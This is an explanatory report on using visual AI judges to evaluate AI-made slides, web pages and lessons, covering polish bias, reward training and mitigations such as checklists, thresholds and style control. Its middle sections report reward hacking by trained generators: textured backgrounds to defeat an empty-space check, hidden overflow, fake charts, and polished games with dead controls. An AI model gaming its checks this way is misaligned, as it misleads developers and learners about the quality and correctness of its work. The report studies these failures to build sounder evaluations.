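A learning test adds a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Its mistakes also differ from a judge's, so an artifact that does well on both is safer to choose than an artifact that does well on just one. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each used a single model as both judge and student, which loses part of that advantage. A model that misreads an exponent when judging a slide will probably misread it when studying the slide too.

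Leaked answers can make a bad lesson look good. In the error-injection test, they raised the learning gain from 3.5 to 4.0 while far transfer fell from 7.5 to 2.5. A similar leak may have accidentally inflated a score in the main benchmark. The largest gain, from 4% to 72%, was on a Wik-Mungkan lesson. The outline given to the slide generators included the translations of *ngangk min* (happy) and *ngangk way* (sad). The lesson's two near-transfer questions test these translations, and the first is also tested in the main test. The student got both near-transfer questions right and neither of the far-transfer ones.

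Text-heavy artifacts suit machine readers. A model can read every line of a very tall P2P poster, but a person at a conference would probably skip most of it. Length penalties help, but they assume every word takes the reader about the same effort. A quiz also rewards detail that an author may have left out on purpose. In Wang and colleagues' tests, posters that researchers made for their own papers contained 96.4% of the key information but scored only 67.6% on the quiz. The low quiz score doesn't mean they were bad posters. Their coverage was high partly because a model drew up the list of key information from those same posters.

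If the student model already knows the material, its quiz score may not reveal a deck's errors at all. *SLATE* tries to avoid this by using obscure languages, but some of its lessons are about Turkish, Yoruba and Dutch, and the student got 70% on the Dutch puzzle before seeing any slides. The problem would be much worse for the two algebra decks. Nearly every current model knows the quadratic formula, so the student could answer 2 and 3 after studying either deck, and the quiz would show no difference between them.

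## What happens when models are trained on visual judges' scores

Training on a judge's scores changes which lessons a generator makes, while picking the best of ten drafts only selects among lessons it already makes. As the judge scores the new drafts and training continues, the generator moves further in the same direction, and any error in the judge's preferences builds up.

Most of the training runs described here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator makes several drafts for one prompt, usually eight, and the judge scores each. Training makes the drafts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a judge gives every draft an extra half point, the average rises by the same amount and the training is unaffected. But if it gives the extra half point only to the better-looking drafts, the generator learns to make more like them.

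The invented judge in the scoring model has an exchange rate of 3.3, so a generator trained on its totals would score higher by giving up three points of accuracy for one point of polish. Such trades may be rare, because improving a slide's palette doesn't require getting a formula wrong. But design and content compete for space on a slide, and a generator makes this kind of trade when it cuts a derivation to fit a large illustration.

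### Layout rules compared with a visual judge

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, trained GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, to lay out slides better. Given the earlier slides of a deck, the model wrote the next one as HTML, eight times for each of about 5,700 prompts. Some copies of the model learned from a VLM's overall scores. Others learned from four measures that software calculates:

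- **Aspect ratio:** the software opens the slide in a browser, measures its full height and compares its shape with the standard 16:9. Overlong slides lose the most.
- **Empty space:** it looks for large areas where the brightness hardly varies, ignoring the edges of the slide.
- **Collisions:** it finds elements that overlap, spill out of their containers or run off the slide.
- **Balance:** it calculates the centre of visual weight and its distance from the middle of the slide, with less tolerance for sideways shifts than for vertical ones.

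People with experience in slide design then scored the layouts without knowing which model had made each slide.

| Reward used in training | GPT-5-mini's score | GPT-5.2's score | People's score | Slides within 5% of 16:9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.65 | 3.99 | 3.31 | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini, reading the code | 4.64 | 4.02 | 3.31 | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini, viewing the slide | 4.75 | 4.03 | 3.35 | 45% |
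| Rules | 4.73 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 75% |
| Rules, rescaled separately | 4.77 | 4.06 | 3.56 | 85% |

Training on GPT-5-mini's visual scores raised the rating GPT-5-mini gave by 0.10 points and the rating people gave by 0.04. The best version of the rules raised GPT-5-mini's rating by 0.12 and people's by 0.25. A developer who saw only GPT-5-mini's scores, 4.75 and 4.77, would think the two methods worked about equally well.

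Pan and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in the model trained on GPT-5-mini's visual scores, which beat the plain rules version when GPT-5-mini judged but lost to it when GPT-5.2 or people did. The evidence is fairly weak, because the gap on GPT-5-mini's score is only 0.02 points, the best rules version scored higher still, and people's ratings rose slightly instead of falling. It seems more likely that the model learned very little from the judge. Training on visual scores from a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano, did cause harm, as the slides had more empty space, more collisions and poorer balance than before.

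The model learned so little from GPT-5-mini's scores partly because they often didn't distinguish between drafts. In about 30% of groups, GPT-5-mini gave all eight drafts the same score, so none was above average and the training discarded the group. With the best rules, this happened in 0.14% of groups. The judge-trained model therefore had fewer useful examples, and the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with a judge that had the same preferences but gave finer scores.

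### A judge that can't see layout

GPT-5.2 agreed only weakly with people about individual slides, with a rank correlation of about 0.22 and a weighted kappa of about 0.19. (Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.) GPT-5.2 tended to give good and bad slides similar, fairly high scores.

GPT-5.2 also gave its own slides an average of 4.15, the highest of any system, while people gave them 3.08, the lowest. A bias toward its own work could explain this. But GPT-5.2 also scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's slides above those from every version of GLM, so its scores may reflect something about the larger models' slides that had little to do with layout.

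Pan and colleagues had annotators label the faults in about 2,000 slides, then gave GPT-5.2 explicit criteria for each fault. It did worst on aspect ratio, accepting nearly every slide's shape, even when the slide was close to square. Its scores would put a distorted slide and a normal one in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 77% for a rule-based check. It did better on empty space (71%), collisions (70%) and balance (77%), but rules beat it on those too. Asking for reasoning or for yes-or-no verdicts didn't help. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and current models may do better.

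The scoring model's invented judge was good at assessing design and bad at detecting errors, but here the judge was bad at a basic part of design. Its scores may reflect a general impression of finish, from colours, icons and neat cards, for example. A generator trained on such scores could end up producing slides that are neither better designed nor more accurate. This is partly a guess, because the study didn't track what else changed in the slides. Training on GPT-5-mini's scores did slightly reduce empty space and collisions, so those scores reflected layout at least a little.

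The study didn't measure accuracy for any of the models. The training included a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should help preserve content, and the study includes sample decks whose content held up. But a reward for fitting slides to 16:9 also encourages the model to cut text, and nothing in the reward checks what it leaves out.

Training on human preferences wouldn't necessarily have made the slides more accurate. The annotators looked for 21 kinds of fault, but not factual error. When the researchers modelled which of two slides the annotators preferred overall, layout got a weight of 4.43 and content 1.61. Content meant only relevance and having enough information, and the slides rarely failed on either. Training a generator on those preferences would therefore give it little reward for fixing a wrong formula.

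### Exploiting the rules

The model also got around the rules. The measure of empty space is based on variation in brightness, so the model added textured backgrounds and background images, which made blank areas count as full. To pass the aspect-ratio check, it used style settings that can hide whatever doesn't fit, such as the last lines of a derivation on an algebra slide.

Pan and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the measuring software. It now removes background images and blurs the slide slightly before looking for empty space, and it deletes the settings that hide overflow before measuring the shape. They avoided penalising the tricks directly because, in their experience, penalties made the model quickly abandon whole kinds of design where mistakes were likely.

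Even without tricks, a slide can satisfy the rules and still be dull. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model brought 95% of slides within 5% of a 16:9 aspect ratio and improved all the other measures, but the model ended up producing only a few safe templates. The advantage of rules is that a person can work out why a texture raised the score and then change the formula, whereas it's much harder to find out why a VLM gave a slide 4.8.

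The gap between the two versions of the rules in the table also matters for rubrics that mix design with accuracy. If a developer adds the scores together, the score that varies most within a group has the most influence on training. For example, if the design scores of eight algebra drafts vary three times as much as their accuracy scores, design has three times the influence, even if the rubric gives both the same weight. The better version of the rules avoids this by rescaling each measure within the group before adding them. Rescaling would give design and accuracy equal influence, but if the judge's accuracy scores are mostly noise, it would amplify that noise.

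### Loopholes in a question to a VLM

A narrow question can also leave loopholes. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) steered an image generator using a VLM's answers to a yes-or-no question about the image. The more strongly the VLM favours "yes", the higher the reward. This method searches during generation and doesn't retrain the generator, but it pushes towards a high score in a similar way.

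One of the prompts is "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", which image generators often get wrong. A generator could print "4:45" on the clock face and leave the hands in the wrong place, and a VLM that reads the text might well answer yes. In the retouched-picture experiment by Hwang and colleagues, writing the instruction on a picture similarly raised judges' scores.

Sabour and colleagues warn that the search can exploit such loopholes and recommend writing detailed questions. For the clock, a question could ask where each hand points and exclude written digits. The search still helped far more than it hurt. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, the share of criteria the images met rose from 58% to about 76% when a different VLM judged them.

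### Games that look good but don't work

In *CogEvol*, Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to make slides and interactive web lessons. For slides, 60% of the reward is a VLM's rating of how well the content fits the request. The other 40% comes from geometric rules about overlaps, use of space, tables and charts, so the VLM rates only content, not layout.

The rules went through five versions as the model learned to exploit them. At one point it imitated charts with styled text to avoid the rules for real charts, so the team added a penalty for fake charts. At another point, a bug weakened the layout rules. In the worst case, content ratings rose by 0.46 points while layout ratings fell by 0.31, and the share of slides with badly broken layouts reached 45%. This is the reverse of polish outranking accuracy, because training worsened whichever quality the reward measured badly,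 which in this case was layout.

For interactive lessons, the reward combines these parts:

| Part of the reward | Share |
|---|---|
| Visual quality, rated by a VLM from a screenshot | 33% |
| Content, rated by a VLM | 25% |
| Whether the controls work, tested by software | 25% |
| Display on tablets and phones | 17% |

Content covers following the request, teaching value and scientific correctness. If these count equally, correctness is worth about 8% of the total.

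The earlier reward scored only still images and didn't effectively test the controls. In one training run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the team made games a third of the examples because they were the model's weakest type. Its game scores then fell by 12.1 points out of 100, while the other types the team had emphasised improved. The games' opening screens looked good, but the games didn't respond properly to the player.

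The team then added a program that presses the buttons and moves the sliders in a browser. It checks whether this changes anything on the page, ignoring changes that would have happened anyway, such as animations. Pages where no control has any effect get zero reward. Without that rule, a good-looking page whose controls did nothing could still get 75% of the reward. Retraining from the same starting point on the same data, with only the reward changed, raised the score on games by 5.8 points.

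The screenshot judge missed much of the decline in games made by the larger, 27-billion-parameter model. After training on the old reward, the model's games scored 9.7 points lower with the old judge but about 36 points lower with the new scoring, which gave them 18.8 out of 100. The same model trained on the new reward instead scored 57.6, though this comparison favours it because it was trained on the reward used for scoring. Human testers also found fewer unusable pages after the fix (3 of 30, compared with 6 of 24), but the samples were small and the prompts differed.

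Tu and colleagues also found that their content judge scored pages far too high. With the early prompts, it gave 97% of one untrained model's pages a 4 or 5 for scientific correctness, compared with 59% for layout. When nearly every draft gets top marks for correctness, the generator can't learn anything from that criterion, whatever its weight. Better descriptions of each score lowered the 97% to 65%. After this and similar changes to the other criteria, the judges' rank correlation with human ratings of 128 pages rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

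Even with the better descriptions, the judge scored correctness least consistently. Over three runs, it gave a page the same correctness score 56% of the time and the same layout score 81% of the time. A generator trained on these scores would get a clearer signal about layout than about scientific correctness.

### Runs that tracked both looks and correctness

To find out whether training for looks reduces accuracy, researchers need to measure both before and after training. *CogEvol* does part of this for slides. After slide training, the larger model's layout score rose from 69.7 to 77.5 and its content score from 89.3 to 92.2. But the content score comes from a VLM and measures whether the slide teaches what the request asked for, so a slide with a false statement could still score well.

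Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a more objective check for web pages in *ReLook*. They trained two small models on scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which received each page's code and three screenshots taken about a second apart. A page that produced no valid screenshot got zero, which stops a model from earning points with plausible code that doesn't run. Adding this rule raised one model's visual score from 24.9 to 25.8 out of 100. The rule doesn't catch pages that render but don't work.

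The full method also lets the model revise its pages using the judge's feedback. The researchers first penalised revisions that lowered the score, and the model responded by revising less often. They then accepted a revision only if it beat the best score so far, and allowed up to ten attempts. The new rule stops the model from avoiding revisions, but repeated attempts may also select revisions that scored high by chance.

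The researchers also ran tests that don't depend on a visual judge. One set runs predefined unit tests on pages, and another checks whether larger web projects work. The visual scores below come from a different VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro. All results are for models working without the judge's help.

| Model | Training | Visual score | Unit tests passed | Project tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21.6 | 65.0% | 3.0% |
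| Qwen2.5-7B | Visual reward | 24.9 | 63.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 25.4 | 67.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.0 | 57.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Visual reward | 21.7 | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full method | 22.3 | 63.8% | 2.9% |

Training on the visual reward alone raised Qwen's visual score by 3.3 points and lowered its unit-test result by 1.75. That drop is small enough to be noise, and Qwen did slightly better on the project tests, so the result is only weak evidence that the model learned to improve appearance in ways that harm function. Llama's unit-test result rose by more than four points, although its visual score barely changed. These runs suggest that visual training often improves function too, but that the size of the visual gain is a poor predictor of the functional gain.

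The judge in that study also received the code, and its rubric covered whether the output followed the request and whether interactions worked, as well as appearance. A judge that scored only appearance might have had a worse effect. Unit tests don't check whether the text on a page is true.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more extreme reward, based only on the answer's format, on models that answer questions about charts. Training multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. These models don't make slides, web pages or videos, so this is only an analogy, but a well-formatted answer, like a well-designed slide, can still be wrong.

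Yao and colleagues also propose a measure that would work for slides. They take the outputs whose reward rose compared with the model before this training, and measure the share that a stronger judge considers reward hacking. In several of their experiments on safety questions, this share was higher than among all outputs, so the training had disproportionately rewarded bad answers. A developer of algebra lessons could likewise start by checking the formulas in the lessons whose visual score rose most during training.

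## Ways to reduce polish bias in an evaluation

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore appearance, but that made no difference to GPT-4.1-mini in the retouched-picture experiment by Hwang and colleagues. Other methods change the questions the judge answers, the material it receives, or the calculation that turns its answers into a ranking. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these methods reduces polish bias in slides, web pages or videos. Most published results measure agreement with human raters, which can rise even if the bias stays the same.

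### Checklists tied to a source document

A checklist replaces "How accurate is this deck, from 1 to 5?" with many yes-or-no questions about what this particular deck should contain. It mainly addresses the judge's weak response to errors (*a* in the scoring model), because each question directs the judge to one place where an error could be.

For *PresentBench*, Chen and colleagues wrote an average of 54 questions per slide-making task. About 13 are about basics such as logical flow, 17 about design, 13 about whether the required content is there, and 11 or 12 about whether that content is correct. The judge also checks each slide for anything the source documents don't support. Each question and each slide check is a separate call, so a ten-slide deck takes about 64 calls.

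The resulting rankings have a correlation of 0.532 with people's rankings, which is better than PPTEval's ratings achieve. But the correlation rose to 0.673 when the researchers left out the slide-by-slide source check, and fell to 0.453 when they left out the design questions. Using only the questions about basics and design seems to give 0.629, and using only the content questions 0.319, although the paper's labels for these two results contradict its tick marks. The human raters typically ranked five decks in about three minutes, and Chen and colleagues think they were unlikely to check facts against the source material in that time. A developer who tuned this checklist to agree with people would therefore remove the source check, which catches invented facts.

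Averaging can also let good design outweigh an error that the checklist catches. *PresentBench* averages five category scores. In a ten-slide deck, the missing 2 would lower the score by 2 points out of 100 for the unsupported slide and by about 1.7 for the incorrect formula, assuming that one of the questions covers the formula. Each failed design question deducts about 1.2 points. The plain algebra deck would therefore lose if it failed four more design questions than the handsome one, even though the judge had caught the handsome deck's error.

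*WebVR* has the most direct comparison of judging with and without a checklist. Five interface experts decided which recreated page was closer to a reference video, for 50 videos, and three model judges tried to match the experts' choices. These are the judges' average agreement rates:

| What the judges received | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video of the page | 66.7% | 79.3% |
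| Both | 64.0% | 86.7% |

Adding the code to the video slightly lowered agreement without a checklist and raised it by 7 points with one. Extra material may help only when the judge has specific things to look for. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the best of the three judges and represents 48 of the 50 pairs.

These checklists cover visible properties such as layout, colour and motion, so the study shows that they improve visual comparison, but not that they help a judge find false statements. The researchers also deleted any question that the reference page failed, which makes sense when the goal is to copy that page. A developer who built a checklist from a model lesson in the same way would delete the questions about that lesson's own mistakes.

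### One criterion per call

Scoring each criterion in a separate call is meant to reduce the halo, *h*. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, separate calls roughly halved the leftover correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measured how much a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria in the prompt. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. On a set of scientific answers, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores for only 26% of the answers when the criteria were shuffled. Repeating an identical prompt reproduced at least 98% of verdicts, so little of this was random variation.

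Some of this interference is not a halo effect, which would move an answer's scores in the same direction. In one example, judging the criteria together raised an answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 but lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2.

More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as a reference judge for the medical conversations. Two of the four models tested agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when judging the criteria separately, and the other two agreed with it more often when judging them together.

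Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made the same comparison using human labels and newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged nine sets of texts, such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, in both ways. Of the 27 differences in accuracy, only four were clearly different from zero:

| Judge and texts | Change from judging criteria separately |
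|---|---|
| Luna, answers to everyday questions | +5.3 points |
| Gemini, assistant replies | +4.5 points |
| Luna, learners' essays | −5.9 points |
| Gemini, learners' essays | −6.1 points |

Only the two essay results remained significant on the paper's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, and both came from judges that did badly whether they judged the criteria separately or together. Luna matched the human label on 14% of essay ratings when it judged the criteria separately and on 20% when it judged them together. Most of the disagreement came from Luna scoring far too low. Separate calls were therefore not generally more accurate here. They cost about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, although they took almost five times as many requests.

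Neither study used images, so their findings may not fully apply to polish bias. Asking about design and accuracy in separate calls stops the judge's verdict on design from influencing its verdict on accuracy. But the judge still sees the polished slide when it assesses accuracy, and the polish could influence that verdict directly.

### Judging the content without the design

A developer can remove the design before an AI judge rates the content. Software extracts the text, formulas, table values and speaker notes from a deck, or the transcript and on-screen text from a video, into one plain format. One call rates accuracy from this text, and another rates design from the images. The accuracy judge never sees the design, so the design can't raise the accuracy rating, and *h* should be close to zero for any content that the text captures.

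Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigQual-Bench*, tested a related arrangement on figures from computer-science papers. They worried about the opposite problem, that a fluent caption might raise a poor picture's score. One model call receives the image, scores its clarity and layout, and lists what it shows. Another receives only the caption and the paragraphs that cite the figure, and lists what they claim. A third compares the two lists. Ordinary code then copies over the original visual scores, so the third call can't change them.

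Staging the work this way reduced average leniency only slightly. On ratings from 1 to 10, GPT-5.6 Sol's leniency fell by 0.010 points, to 0.012, and GLM-4.6V's fell by 0.030, to 0.072. There was little leniency to remove, and Deng and colleagues also call the gap between the methods small.

Text can also make errors easier for a judge to detect. In the game study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged far more matched pairs correctly when it was given written facts instead of pictures.

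A judge that sees only text or code misses content that appears only in the picture. The algebra deck's parabola could wrongly cross the axis at 4 and 6 even if every sentence on the slide is correct. The text also won't show that an axis is cut off, or that a label covers the number it should explain. In *InteractScience*, a judge that received only the code of a science demonstration barely agreed with experts. *WebVR* warns that such a judge may give high marks to a page that renders blank.

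Extraction can also introduce or hide errors. Software may turn x² into x2, and it will miss a formula that the author pasted in as a picture. A VLM that transcribes the slide might write the usual formula instead of the one shown, restoring a 2 that the slide left out. Before relying on a transcription, a developer should plant a few errors in the slides and check that they appear in the transcription.

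A compromise is to keep the diagrams and put every deck into the same plain theme before judging its content. This removes differences in fonts, backgrounds and colour schemes, but charts and photos usually keep their own styling. Someone also has to check that the new theme hasn't pushed text off the slide or removed a colour that carried meaning.

### Running the artifact

A judge that uses the page can check whether a button works, which a screenshot can't show. This evidence doesn't depend on how the page looks, so it raises *a* for faults in behaviour.

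*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) separates using a page from scoring it. An AI agent first explores the page as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps, without seeing the requirements. Counters inserted into the code record which statements have run. If three actions in a row reach no new code, another model reads the code that hasn't run yet and suggests what to try. A judge then checks each requirement (about 14 per page) and must cite a recorded step, page state or screenshot for each verdict, and code that never ran doesn't count as evidence.

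The suggestions about unused code slightly raised the median share of functions that the agent had run, from 91.9% to 94.3% on 360 pages. The full method, which also scores looks and ease of use, agreed with people on 85.3% of 197 pairs. Agreement was 73.8% on the pairs with nearly equal scores and 90.9% on the rest. The study doesn't report results for the same judge without running the pages, so we can't tell how much running them improved agreement.

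One disagreement between Liu and colleagues' method and a human rater is a rare real example of a crossed pair. Of two pages made for the same request, one had a polished interface but crashed soon after the player started the game, while the other looked sparse but had a working Sudoku game. The method chose the working game and the rater chose the polished page, even though other annotators had already reviewed the votes. The rater may have considered the crash less important or may not have reached it. Choosing the working page lowered the method's agreement rate.

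Looks also predicted quality much less well for individual pages than for the models that made them. Average scores for looks and ease of use correlated at 0.85 across the 17 models in the study. Across individual pages, looks correlated at only 0.36 with ease of use and 0.32 with meeting the requirements. These figures fit the earlier argument that looks are more useful for comparing generators than for choosing among drafts.

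Having an agent run a page has two main weaknesses. The agent may miss a working feature or fail to operate it, and the page then loses marks for the agent's mistake. A page can also respond to every click and still be wrong. A quadratic equation solver with the wrong formula would pass a test that only checks whether its buttons respond. The test therefore has to include a problem with a known answer, such as x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose solutions are 2 and 3.

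Software can recompute the worked examples on slides. If a slide uses a wrong formula and gives 4 as a root of x² − 5x + 6, substituting 4 gives 2 instead of 0, which reveals the error however good the slide looks. This only works for content a program can calculate, so it won't help with a history lesson.

### Averages, separate scores and thresholds

The simplest way to stop design points from making up for errors is to report the scores separately instead of adding them up. This works well when a person reads the results. But separate scores don't determine which of ten drafts an automatic pipeline should keep, so developers often average them anyway.

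Evaluators who average several scores into one should check how widely each score varies, since the one that varies most has the most influence. In *WebCraftBench*, average scores for looks differed by 26.8 points between the best and worst models, but the three scores for meeting requirements differed by only 7 to 10 points. Liu and colleagues therefore standardise the scores before averaging them, by dividing each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation. MiniMax-M3, whose pages looked close to average but met the fewest requirements, comes last of the 17 models on the standardised scores. A plain average of the published scores for looks, ease of use and requirements would have put it 15th, ahead of Kimi-K2.7-Code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

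Standardising gives each score equal influence, so it would reduce the influence of accuracy in a set of lessons that varied more in accuracy than in looks. The standardised results also depend on which models are in the comparison.

An accuracy threshold removes the trade-off below a certain level. Any artifact that falls short is out, and design counts only among those that pass. These are the two algebra decks again, with the invented ratings from the four-version test and a threshold of 4 for accuracy:

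| Deck | Accuracy | Design | Average | Rank by average | Rank with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handsome, wrong | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.00 | 1 | Rejected |
| Plain, correct | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.45 | 2 | 1 |

The threshold reverses the ranking without any change to the judge, but it has to be above 3.8 and no higher than 4.3, a range of only half a point. If both decks were plain, the wrong one would have an accuracy rating of 3.2 and the range would be 1.1 points, so the halo from the design removes more than half of it. A threshold also can't help with a lesson where the wrong deck gets the higher accuracy rating, which happened in 12 of the 40 lessons in the invented test.

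It's usually better to base the threshold on specific checks, such as rejecting any lesson whose main formula is wrong. The developer then has to decide in advance which errors are serious enough to reject a lesson, because rejecting lessons for any flaw would leave very few. False alarms also add up. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of correct items, a flawless deck that has to pass 50 independent checks will pass them all only 36% of the time. Checking each failure a second time would prevent most of these false alarms.

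A cap is a milder version of a threshold. Under the rubric used by Deng and colleagues, a caption that leaves out a key metric can score at most 6 out of 10 for consistency with its figure, however good it is otherwise. Their automated judge enforces caps like this one in ordinary code, so they don't depend on the model following the rule.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SciDiagramEdit*, do the reverse and put the threshold on looks. They trained an AI agent's written instructions for editing scientific diagrams. Their score is

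score = looks × correctness.

Correctness is the share of checklist questions that the edited diagram passes. Looks is 1 if a VLM rates the edit at least as polished as the version the paper's authors drew, and 0 otherwise. A plain edit that passes the whole checklist gets 0, while a polished edit that fails half of it gets 0.5.

Sun and colleagues argue that an edit is useful only if it is both faithful and presentable. They also found that agents editing a diagram's code tended to do badly on looks, and they wanted training to focus on that weakness. Requiring both is reasonable for researchers, who often need a figure they can publish, but it can favour the less accurate system. Sun and colleagues' own agent passed 93.2% of checklist questions and met the standard for looks in 51.5% of comparisons. The image generator GPT-Image-2 passed 88.2% and met the standard in 63.7%. If looks and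 correctness were independent, the combined scores would be about 0.48 for the agent and 0.56 for GPT-Image-2. In one example, GPT-Image-2 produced a clean diagram in which an arrow pointed to the wrong panel.

For lessons, a developer could switch the roles in the same formula, so that a lesson gets credit for its design only if it is correct.

### Adjusting rankings for style

Public arenas rank AI models by asking users to vote between two outputs. They can't tell voters what to care about, so some estimate the effect of style and subtract it. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced this method for text answers in 2024 and called it *style control*.

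The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator a strength, θ, and predicts the result of a vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each *x* measures how much the two outputs differ in one feature. For text, a typical *x* is the difference in length divided by the combined length. Each β is that feature's effect on voters, which is the same for every generator. The arena estimates all the strengths and effects together from the votes, then ranks the generators by θ, which estimates how they would do if their outputs had the same style.

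Suppose one slide generator beats another in 70% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.85. Its decks are also one point better looking on average, and the regression estimates that a point of looks adds 0.6. That leaves 0.25, so the generator would be expected to win about 56% of votes between equally good-looking decks. (These numbers are invented.)

Chatbot Arena adjusted its ranking for response length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. The adjustment moved some small chatbots down the ranking and some stronger ones up. This suggests that style had affected the votes, but it doesn't prove that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

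The main danger of controlling for style is removing real quality along with it. In *SLATE*, the decks with the most complete visual aids produced the largest learning gains. An arena that controlled for the number of visuals would remove that advantage from its scores. The evaluator therefore has to decide which features count as polish, because the regression can't determine this.

The method also can't separate looks from content when one generator always makes beautiful decks and another always makes plain ones, because the votes between them don't reveal why people prefer the first. Polish is much harder to measure than length. The formula also assumes that polish always has the same effect. If polish mainly makes voters overlook errors, as in the interaction in the four-version test, the adjustment will be too small for decks with errors and too large for correct ones.

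Style control corrects a ranking of generators after the votes are collected. It does not change the judge, so if a developer uses that judge to choose among drafts, its choices will still have the original bias.

### Training the judge

A developer can also train the judge on pairs in which the more polished artifact is the worse one. The training rewards the judge for choosing the better artifact, so the judge loses reward when it favors polish. This could reduce the halo effect and improve the judge's response to errors.

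Further training by Park and colleagues cut a small judge's failure rate on fluent but wrong answers from 23.5% to 14.3%. This is the closest result for visual judges, but the answers were text about images, and nobody seems to have published a similar result for slides, web pages or videos.

Training can also reduce interference between criteria. The rubric-interference study trained judges to give the same verdicts on a whole checklist as they give on one criterion at a time. For Qwen3-8B on scientific answers, the share of matching verdicts rose from 77% to 91%. A larger model trained on the same kind of answers also became more consistent on general instructions, from 72% to 82%, but Qwen3-32B didn't improve on the medical conversations. This training doesn't teach the judge to ignore style, and because the judge learns from its own single-criterion verdicts, it will keep any mistakes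 it makes in them.

If the polished deck is wrong in every training pair, the judge can get a perfect score by always choosing the plainer one, and it will then penalise good design. A balanced training set would include four versions of each lesson (polished and correct, polished and wrong, plain and correct, plain and wrong), so that polish doesn't predict which deck is correct.

The judge may also learn to detect only the kinds of error that the developer planted. A model trained on missing digits might become good at finding them and still accept a false explanation. To detect this, the developer should reserve some types of error for testing. If the generator then trains on the new judge's scores, the developer should repeat the test, because the generator's outputs may expose weaknesses in the judge that the original pairs didn't.

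### A short evaluation procedure

For a developer who wants to compare AI-made lessons, these methods fit together as follows:

1. **Write the checks first.** List the facts, formulas and behaviours that must be correct, using a source document or answer key. Mark the errors that should disqualify a lesson, and keep the design questions in a separate list.
2. **Test the judge.** Run the four-version test on a few dozen lessons with the kinds of error that matter. If the judge misses errors even in the plain decks, fix that before worrying about polish.
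3. **Check the content.** Give the judge the extracted text and the image of each slide, and ask about one item at a time. Use software to operate web pages and recalculate worked examples.
4. **Reject, then rank.** Remove lessons with disqualifying errors after confirming each one. Rank the rest by how well they teach, with a quiz if possible, and use design to decide between close results.
5. **Check the winners again.** The top-scoring drafts are the most likely to have benefited from the judge's mistakes.

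A subject expert should write or approve the checks when there is no reliable source document. The expert should also review a lesson when its text and images seem to conflict, when the content is in a diagram that the judge can't read reliably, or when an error could hurt someone, as in a lesson on drug doses.

Disagreement between model judges is a useful reason to call in the expert, but agreement isn't a good reason to skip the review, because the judges can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three ordinary model judges on 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Taking the median of the three judges' scores was never clearly better than using the best single judge.

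The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the lessons that passed. If 30 sampled lessons contain no serious errors, the true rate of lessons with serious errors could still be up to about 10%, so a high-stakes course needs a larger sample. Ideally, the expert reads the plain text before seeing the finished design, and sees the judge's scores only after the review.
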